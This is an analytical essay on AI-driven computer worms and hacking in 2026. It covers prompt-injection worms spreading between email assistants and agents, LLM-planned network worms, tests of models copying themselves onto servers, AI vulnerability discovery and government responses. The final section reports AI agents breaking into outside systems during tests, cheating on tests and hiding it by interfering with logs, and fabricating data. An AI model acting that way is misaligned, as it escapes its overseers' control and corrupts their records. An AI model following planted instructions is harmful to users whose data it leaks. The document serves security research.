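A more dependable approach is to limit what the assistant can do after it has read something. Microsoft did something similar after ILOVEYOU, when it changed Outlook to require the user's permission before other programs could use it. AI agents can also require permission, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to approve each action.

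### Morris II

Morris II, named after the worm of 1988, was the first demonstration of a worm that spread by prompt injection. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) designed it to target email assistants that draft messages. These assistants keep the user's mail in a database and look up related messages whenever they write a new one.

The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, and the assistant stores it with the rest of the mail. Later the assistant retrieves the email while drafting a reply. The model may then follow the instructions, copy them into the reply and add private details from the user's other messages. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle starts again without anyone having to open an attachment.

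In the tests, infected assistants compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails they wrote. The calculation used for Melissa implies that the outbreak would grow if each infected assistant wrote more than about five emails to uninfected users before someone cleaned it up. Many office workers send that many emails in a morning, though not all of their contacts would have a vulnerable assistant.

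Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an assistant they had built, using published emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They did not attack any commercial product. The worm was also easy to notice, because its instructions and the stolen details appeared in the message. An attacker might hide the instructions, but anyone who read the draft before sending it would still see the stolen details.

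The researchers also built a filter that checks for unusual similarity between the model's input and its output, because a worm of this kind has to copy itself from one to the other. The filter caught every copy of the worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of normal emails. It was less accurate on Hillary Clinton's published emails, which differed from its training emails, and nobody had tried to write a worm to evade it.

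Even with a low rate of false alarms, someone who sends 66 emails a day would see about one warning a day, nearly always about a harmless message. Users might switch the filter off, as they could with Word 97's macro warning.

### Worms that spread between agents

Agents have more capabilities for a worm to exploit than email assistants do. Zhang and colleagues tested a worm against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It can run commands and manage files, and each time it starts, it loads text files containing instructions for how it should behave.

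The worm persuades an agent to add the worm's text to one of those files. The agent then reads that text each time it starts and passes it to other agents in the same chat channels. The Concept virus did much the same with Word's startup template.

On a closed test network, the worm succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five language models. The rate was 82 percent when it spread through add-ons, which users can publish on OpenClaw's marketplace without a mandatory code review. An adapted version worked about as well on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program.

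The worm spread through chains of up to five agents. It became less effective along the chain mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. ILOVEYOU did not have this problem because computers copy a script exactly. If the 63 percent rate held at every step, the worm would get through a given chain of five about one time in ten. But a worm can spread along many chains at once, and at the same rate, an infected agent in a channel with ten others would infect about six of them.

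A worm could spread even with a much lower success rate. Wang and Saxena used published success rates for prompt injection to calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even with the most resistant of the leading models in the test they used. The threshold is the same as in the Melissa example, so with ten readers the worm only has to take over slightly more than one in ten.

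A variety of agent products may also offer less protection than the variety of operating systems did against the Morris worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a worm that spread between different agent programs in three steps without being adapted to each one. A worm written in English can work on any agent that reads English. But the paper gives some success rates only in general terms, such as "high", and withholds the names of the three programs because their makers were still working on fixes, so the worm's reliability is hard to judge.

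Reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing, because planted text does no harm until an agent that still has the power to act on it reads it back. Zha and Wang therefore propose that the software label text from outside, keep it out of files that the agent trusts, and restrict risky actions after the agent has read it. They prove that this stops worms that spread through stored files, provided the software never loses track of which text came from outside. That condition is hard to meet, because agents constantly summarize and combine what they read.

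### Protections that nobody had switched on

OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm completely by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues examined publicly available configurations and found that none had the critical protections enabled. The result is discouraging, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical.

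By default, OpenClaw also ran whatever commands the model chose, without a second check. Many users gave the agent standing instructions to act without asking permission. Microsoft had solved a similar problem in Windows XP by turning the firewall on by default. That fix is harder for agents, because a sandbox that is on by default would block some of what people install OpenClaw to do.

Commercial products have had serious weaknesses too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) lists 21 incidents in which prompt injection worked like malware, six of them involving AI tools for businesses. In one, an attacker could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak a company's data by sharing a Google document or calendar invitation. In another, an email could make Microsoft's Copilot do the same without the recipient clicking on anything.

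The list classes three of its 21 cases as worms: Morris II; a 2024 attack on groups of cooperating agents; and AgentHopper, which targeted AI programming assistants in 2025. A fourth, an attack on ChatGPT, could also copy itself. The list includes laboratory demonstrations such as Morris II, so it does not measure how much crime there has been.

### The Toronto worm

The second kind of worm spreads by breaking into computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions described one that used a language model to plan its attacks. It examined each machine for a weakness and wrote its own commands to exploit it, whereas Code Red tried the same exploit on every machine. If an attack failed, the Toronto worm tried something else.

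In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A company can refuse dangerous requests or close an attacker's account when it runs the model itself, but it can't do either for a copy running on someone else's machine.

The model needed a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, a type found in data centers and research laboratories. When the worm took over a computer with such a processor, it could install another copy of the model there. Smaller machines ran only the worm's own program and sent queries to a computer that had the model, so the worm could use devices far too weak to run the model themselves, such as cameras. Tom Vazdar, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that this made a camera "a thinking node in the attack network", but that overstates the camera's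 role, because it only passed queries on.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers), including Linux and Windows systems and small internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were well-known vulnerabilities, including the one that EternalBlue exploited in 2017, and others were careless settings or factory passwords.

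In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm found an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 percent) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The paper gives the share of the network controlled as 73.8 percent, but that figure is the number of machines controlled divided by the number of vulnerabilities found.

Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm made up for these failures because other copies attacked the same machines again. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 percent of the time.

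The worm could also exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. The researchers set up three targets with flaws that became public in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to published information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues write that such a worm could use a new flaw within hours of its disclosure. The experiment did not test that speed, but adding a document to the worm's library takes little time.

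The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attack, whereas ILOVEYOU's variants had all needed a person to edit the script. Because a copy could alter any software on a machine it controlled, the researchers placed their safeguards outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. They also left parts of the method out of the published paper.

### Copying the model as well

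A month earlier, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had tested whether a model could break into a server and install a complete copy of itself there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the address of a server with a simple planted flaw. Each agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, transfer the model and the software around it, and start the copy.

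The most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed the task in 16 of 48 attempts (33 percent), excluding 11 others in which it refused to take part. This exclusion is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could do, because anyone with the model's files can train it not to refuse.

In a separate test, the same model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw on each. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start, then left it alone. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

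News reports often gave a higher figure of 81 percent, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude was installing a copy of a Qwen model, since its own files stay on Anthropic's servers. The result therefore shows that Claude could break into an easy target and set up another company's model there, not that it could copy itself. The improvement between versions is more informative, since Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded only 6 percent of the time.

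Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying that the world is "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments offer limited support for that claim, because the agents copied themselves only after someone told them to. Air and colleagues also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its own tests. The more immediate concern is that a person will deliberately release such a worm.

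Each copy also needed a server that could run the model. The larger Qwen model's files came to about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's 404-byte packet, and sending them over a one-gigabit connection takes at least 16 minutes or so. Few servers on the internet have a suitable processor. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for a real worm would probably be finding suitable servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

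### Cheap devices

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic warned that this obstacle might not last. Its security researchers had found that cheap TV boxes could run capable AI models (Kovacs, *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Small models might be only months away from copying themselves between such devices without human help (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets*, 2026).

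This was a forecast of what small models would soon be able to do. Running a model on a TV box is much easier than getting that model to break into the next box. Anthropic also has some commercial interest in drawing attention to the dangers of freely available models, because they compete with the large models it sells. But the forecast fits Palisade's finding that a model small enough to run on a single processor could already complete the whole cycle on easy targets.

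The devices resemble the home computers of 2001. They stay online day and night, and many owners never update them or change the factory password. In 2016 the Mirai worm, which used no AI, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, mostly by trying a short list of factory passwords. A worm that carried a language model could also look for other weaknesses when the passwords failed.

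Home routers would still block many attacks from outside, as they did after 2004. They would help less once a worm was inside, because an infected TV box can usually reach the other devices in the house.

### Compared with Code Red

The new worms are much slower than the old ones and need far more computing power, but a single patch does less to stop them.

| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Toronto worm | Palisade's chain |
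|---|---|---|---|
| Where it ran | The public internet | An isolated network of 33 machines | Four cloud servers |
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | 20.4 on average | 3 |
| Speed | Half of its targets in about 7 hours | Half of the network in about 5 days | 3 machines in 2 hours 41 minutes |
| Computing power | Any vulnerable web server | At least one large graphics processor within reach | A large graphics processor on every machine |
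| Effect of one patch | Protects the machine completely | Closes one way in | Closes one way in |

The Toronto worm was slow because it had to query a language model hundreds of times for each target. It reached half of 33 machines in five days, which gives a *K* of about 0.03 per hour in the growth model used for Code Red, a sixtieth of Code Red's 1.8. Even this figure overstates the worm's growth, because the growth model assumes exponential spread, while the Toronto worm spread at a steady rate at first and then slowed down. New copies did not speed it up much, perhaps because they soon had to compete for the few machines that were left.

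Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have made the worm look faster than it was. To run several experiments at once, they let all the copies share a pool of graphics processors instead of making each one rely on captured machines. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in about 69 percent of 32 attempts.

Palisade's agents took about 54 minutes to make each copy. If every copy kept trying and succeeded in a third of its attempts, the number of copies would double roughly every two hours, compared with every 23 minutes for Code Red. This estimate assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable servers with the right processors, at addresses the agents already know.

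The shortage of targets matters more for an AI worm than it did for Code Red, which tried addresses so quickly that it could spread even though nearly every attempt missed. A worm that spends hours studying each target couldn't spread with that many misses, so it would first have to find promising machines by ordinary scanning, which would show up on a network telescope.

Patching is less effective against the new worms than it was against the old ones. The machines in the Toronto network had many different weaknesses, so a patch for any one weakness would have protected only a few machines. Making computers more varied, as Dan Geer and his colleagues recommended in 2003, would not help much either, because the worm took over both Linux and Windows machines in the same run.

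Patching a fixed set of flaws was not always enough to stop earlier worms, contrary to what Guan and colleagues say, because NotPetya and the Morris worm could also get in with passwords. Those worms could switch between a few methods that their creators had prepared, whereas the Toronto worm could work out new ones, including ways to exploit careless settings that no software update would fix. It still needed a weakness on each machine, so every patch and changed password reduced its chances.

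### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism concerns the test conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking them, told Fortune (2026) that the Toronto worm had spread to deliberately vulnerable targets, while real companies have monitoring and login barriers. But he also called the study an "important warning sign". He had earlier compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", and thought its results might look far less frightening with even a medium level of monitoring.

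The objection is largely right. Every machine in the Toronto network had a planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Those conditions were closer to an office network of 2001 than to a well-run one of 2026. Each of Palisade's servers had one flaw that was easy to exploit, and stored its login details where real websites rarely do.

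Both papers describe these limits. Guan and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the worm could reason about unfamiliar machines, and that they chose types of weakness from official lists of weaknesses that attackers really use. They also argue that their main finding does not depend on how well this particular model performed. The study shows that the parts can work together, but not how far the worm would get against a defender, because it never faced one.

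The worms were also conspicuous. The Toronto researchers deliberately built theirs without concealment features, and ordinary monitoring could detect the patterns it left. They expect a criminal to add such features. Palisade's copies required very large file transfers and heavy use of graphics processors. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI move such files every day, and that the agents transferred them in several ways, so there was no single pattern to block. They add that a copy took at most an hour to make, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure covers intruders of all kinds, many of whom were trying to stay hidden, so a worm that moved 119 gigabytes at a time would probably attract attention sooner.

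The Toronto worm was slow, whereas Slammer left defenders no time to respond. The researchers say that five days gives them more time than older worms did, but they expect that time to shrink as models and processors improve. A company that noticed a present-day AI worm on the first day could still disconnect most of its machines before the worm reached them.

Experts agree less about how urgent the problem is. David Lie, a Toronto professor who had commented on the manuscript, told Scientific American it was a "wake-up call". An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought self-copying AI was probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary crime. That ranking seems sensible for a company with a security team. Households and small businesses rarely have anyone watching their networks, so O'Reilly's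 reassurance about monitoring does not apply to them.

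## AI that finds vulnerabilities faster than they are patched

The Toronto worm exploited known kinds of weakness. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find many new vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a few weeks of testing turned up thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and first gave access to selected companies and software projects, so that they could patch their products before attackers had anything comparable.

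### What Mythos Preview found and what it cost

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each studied one file, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and reported any they found. A final copy read the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

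The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers number the data they send over the internet, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start, so an attacker could claim a start about two billion places from the real data. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare two positions overflowed, and the start seemed to lie both before the gap and after everything reported so far. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed.

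The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and it found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer measure of the cost. The researchers also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

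The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a computer but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was more worrying than either flaw. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, then patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for them, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

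Mythos made 181 successful attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and several of those attempts may have exploited the same flaw. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) wrongly describes this as Mythos turning flaws it had found itself into 181 usable attacks.

Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that gave anyone who could connect to a FreeBSD file server complete control of it, without a password. A network worm needs this kind of exploit. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for one in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for the model's limited release.

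Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits when people think they are powerful. But it hired outside experts to check 198 of the reports, and in 89 percent of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Mozilla's patches, described below, are stronger evidence.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic's program for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense, because a single patch from Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of computers.

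When Anthropic announced the project, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found. Much of the delay came from checking, because the model found vulnerabilities faster than people could review them. Anthropic had human experts confirm the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping developers, many of whom are volunteers.

Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's in British government tests, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an equivalent would have become available for anyone to download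 between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its measurements did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump in closed models' skills.

Anthropic widened access as the head start shrank. In August it added a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to its security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it let any security team apply to a new program with three levels of access.

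### Breaking into a hardened network

Finding a flaw in a program is only part of an attack on a company. AISI tests whether models can carry out the rest by having them try to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

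AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find. Its three separate groups of Windows computers, for office work, administration and research, followed many recommended security practices, such as encrypting internal traffic and giving administrators a special workstation. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no network password. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research computers.

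On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

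Besides trying known techniques, the models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

The conditions still favoured the attacker, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
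- The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms.
- One of Windows' stronger defenses for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

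The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. The lack of a human response is probably the most important of these conditions, because in fifteen hours a security team working in shifts could notice an intruder and disconnect machines.

AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. For the first, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up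 from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

AI models' hacking ability has grown faster than forecast. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI's estimate was down to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

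### Healey's forest fire

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, was working on security at an investment bank when the Slammer worm spread in January 2003. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it installed patches. In July 2026 Healey argued that AI would bring such times back for some years.

His argument uses two factors, vulnerability and deception. Vulnerability is how many systems an attacker can break into, and deception is the skill of getting in and staying hidden. An attacker who wants to hit as many targets as possible depends mostly on vulnerability, while a spy who wants particular documents from a well-guarded office needs deception.

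In the first period, up to about 2004, vulnerability mattered far more than deception. Spies and thieves used deception, as when Vladimir Levin stole $10 million from Citibank in 1994, but such cases were rare. Worms caused most of the trouble, and even a well-run security department could not keep them out of the flawed Microsoft software that nearly everyone used.

Deception then became more important because Microsoft improved its products, companies bought several layers of defense, and professional criminals and intelligence agencies replaced amateurs. But vulnerability still determined how widely an attack could spread. In 2021, for example, a group linked to China used flaws in Microsoft's mail server to break into tens of thousands of machines and made almost no attempt to hide.

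In Healey's third period, AI finds flaws by the tens of thousands and defenders cannot patch them in time. He borrows a comparison from Rob Joyce, a former White House official, who likened this to a great forest fire that clears away old software. Healey expects "years of hell" before software with far fewer flaws eventually replaces it. Deception may then matter most again.

He doubts that AI defenses will spare most people this. They will protect organizations with large security budgets and customers of the big AI and cloud companies, but mostly not factory controls, medical devices, satellites or home routers. Countries without leading AI companies would have to depend on American or Chinese ones for their security, and could lose access for political reasons.

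Healey's history is right about Code Red and Slammer but fits the email worms badly. He lists Melissa and ILOVEYOU among the attacks driven by vulnerability, but neither needed a software flaw in the strict sense. Both depended on fooling the recipient. By deception, Healey mostly means hiding an intruder, which those worms did not attempt. However, language models also write convincing messages, and he cites a finding that AI-written phishing emails now work better than those written by human testers. A return to the conditions of 2000 could therefore also bring back the kind of deception the email worms used.

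### Three hours and 243 days

Healey bases much of his case on three numbers. He writes that five years ago, about ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it. He says the gap is now three hours, while organizations take 243 days on average to install a patch.

The comparison overstates the danger because the two figures measure different things. Three hours is the time until the first attack on anyone, and most organizations will not be the first target. The 243 days is an average over organizations and flaws, which a few very slow cases can raise a lot. For example, if owners patched 80 percent of machines after 30 days and the other 20 percent after three years, the average would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 1,095 = 243 days, even though most machines were patched within a month. These percentages are invented, but Healey does not give the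 median, which would show whether the typical organization is that slow.

The shorter time between patch and exploit still matters. Code Red appeared 24 days after the patch that blocked it, and Slammer about six months after. An administrator who patched within a week was safe from both, but nobody who tests patches before installing them can finish in three hours.

AI probably shortens the time between a patch's release and an exploit for the flaw it fixes, because a model can work back from the patch to the flaw faster than the people behind "Exploit Wednesday" could. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview produced eight different exploits from known vulnerabilities within hours, for well under $20,000.

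Automatic updates, which hardly existed in 2001, are the best answer to Healey for ordinary computers, but they would still be too slow if an attack came three hours after the patch. The Windows computers in the 2006 study of Microsoft's update service checked for patches about every 20 hours. If they check at random times, only 15 percent will have checked within three hours of a patch's release. Firewalls and home routers have to protect the rest. They work well for a laptop at home, but not for a company's web or mail server, which has to accept connections from strangers.

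### Defenders have the same tools

Mozilla has the best evidence that AI can help defenders more than attackers. It fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 while working with Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it fixed 271 after using an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that software makers had long accepted that they could not remove every flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for nearly everyone. Mozilla now thinks that defenders can "win, decisively". Its technology chief, Bobby Holley, argues that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can finally find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw that a top human researcher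 could not have found. If AI finds the same kinds of flaws as people, only faster, a software maker that searches first leaves few for attackers to find.

Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of fuzzing, a method of testing software by feeding it huge amounts of random data. When programmers began using it, people feared that it would help attackers. It did at first, but fuzzing is now a standard way to secure open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course after a difficult transition.

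Ross Anderson's arithmetic from 2001 shows why AI could plausibly make security worse at first and better later. In his example, an attacker finds one of a product's million bugs and the defenders find 1 percent. If AI makes both sides *S* times faster, the attacker finds about *S* bugs, and the defenders miss a share of e^(−*S*/100) of all bugs. The attacker then has about *S* · e^(−*S*/100) bugs that the defenders do not know about, a number that rises until *S* reaches 100 and then falls toward zero.

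| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Share the defenders miss | Attacker's bugs unknown to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 500 times | 500 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

If attackers and defenders get better at finding bugs at the same rate, attackers first benefit a lot and then have almost nothing left to find. But the calculation assumes that programmers add no new bugs and that every bug the defenders find disappears from every computer at once. Firefox comes close to meeting the second condition because Mozilla controls the code and the browser updates itself, but most software doesn't come close. Where patches spread slowly, attackers can also use the bugs that defenders have already found and announced.

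Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives another reason why attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same AI tools. An attacker's AI agent can clearly tell whether an exploit has worked, and a failure usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Successful defense is also harder to recognize, because nothing happens. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to approve each risky step, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way", as Martin (2026) reported in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

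The NCSC's annual report six weeks later said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can change them, but that they will have to invest to realize it. The two views are compatible if Chismon is right about the next few years and the report about the longer run.

### What an attack costs

Computing costs, which once looked like a limit on attackers, are now low for a single target. Breaking into a network like Zero Energy costs a median of $168, less than a few hours of a professional tester's time. Searching a major program for new flaws costs thousands of dollars, which a criminal gang could afford but perhaps not a student like the one who wrote the CIH virus.

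Cost still limits how many networks an attacker can hit by running a model against each one. At $168 per run, attacking 10,000 networks would cost $1.7 million, and each run would take most of a day. Code Red infected 359,000 machines at no cost to its author. But an attacker could pay for a model only once, to write a reliable exploit for a common program, and then use a small ordinary worm to carry that exploit to every vulnerable machine for free.

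Access may limit criminals more than price does. The leading companies block most hacking requests, and AISI had to test the OpenAI models with those blocks removed. Criminals get around this by using open-weight models, which have so far been weaker, or by buying stolen access to closed models, which has so far been less dependable.

### Machines that nobody patches

Healey's argument is strongest for equipment that rarely gets patches, because the forest fire cannot clear out old software on a machine that nobody will replace. A hospital cannot easily restart a scanner during the day, and a factory may run the same control computer for twenty years. Many makers of cheap home devices stop issuing updates soon after the sale, if they issue any.

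AI has also made flaws in such equipment easier to find. In November 2026, Geller reported on newly discovered flaws in the software inside internet-connected devices, which also exposed weaknesses in critical infrastructure (*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, 2026). Defenders can run the same searches. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has offered free AI scans to railroads, hospitals and other operators (Geller, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads*, 2026). However, a scan helps a hospital only if someone can then fix the vulnerable machine or move it to a separate network.

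The usual response is to isolate vulnerable machines from networks that attackers can reach. This protects many factories and hospitals, but a single overlooked connection can defeat it. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the Slammer worm got in through a connection that bypassed the firewall.

### Whether mass exploitation has returned

The flood of patches that Healey expected has arrived. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in one month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws, but Horne warned of a "real prospect" of one within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blamed old systems that organizations had kept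 running to save money.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using programs that security companies had designed to test their customers' defenses, and that direct AI agents through a break-in. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new, and that basic precautions could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect.

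The two statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can become more common without a large rise in the total if attackers use AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The age of the weaknesses is not very reassuring, because the network worms of 2001 to 2003 also exploited old weaknesses.

Some security companies describe a worse autumn. *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves* (todb, 2026), a post for runZero, reports a wave of unusual events in October, including one called PHP2Shell. RunZero sells products for finding exposed machines, so it has an incentive to stress the danger, but its account is still a reason not to treat the NCSC's picture of Britain as complete.

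By early December 2026, AI had clearly sped up the discovery of flaws, and attackers were using it more. Neither the NCSC's statements nor Healey's article describes a new self-spreading outbreak on the scale of Code Red. But a few months without one are weak evidence against Healey's forecast, because the patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for half a year before anyone released the worm.

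## What governments have done about AI hacking, compared with the response to the worms

Governments acted on AI hacking in 2026 mostly because of accidents during AI companies' own tests. Congress held hearings, Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI, and the European Commission prepared to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December Congress had passed no law in response.

### The incidents of 2026

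In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described the break-in to a Senate subcommittee. By his account, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

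Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three outside organizations. (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, writes that both companies' models hacked Hugging Face, but other accounts attribute that break-in to OpenAI's agents alone.)

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of other misbehavior during training or testing. Its models had tried to conceal mistakes, made up data and acted without permission. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* also quotes the company as doubting that the industry could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI disclosed another four cases a month later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the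 four as critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

Some of these cases involved only dishonest work inside a test, not a break-in. The number of cases also depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so it can't show whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents.
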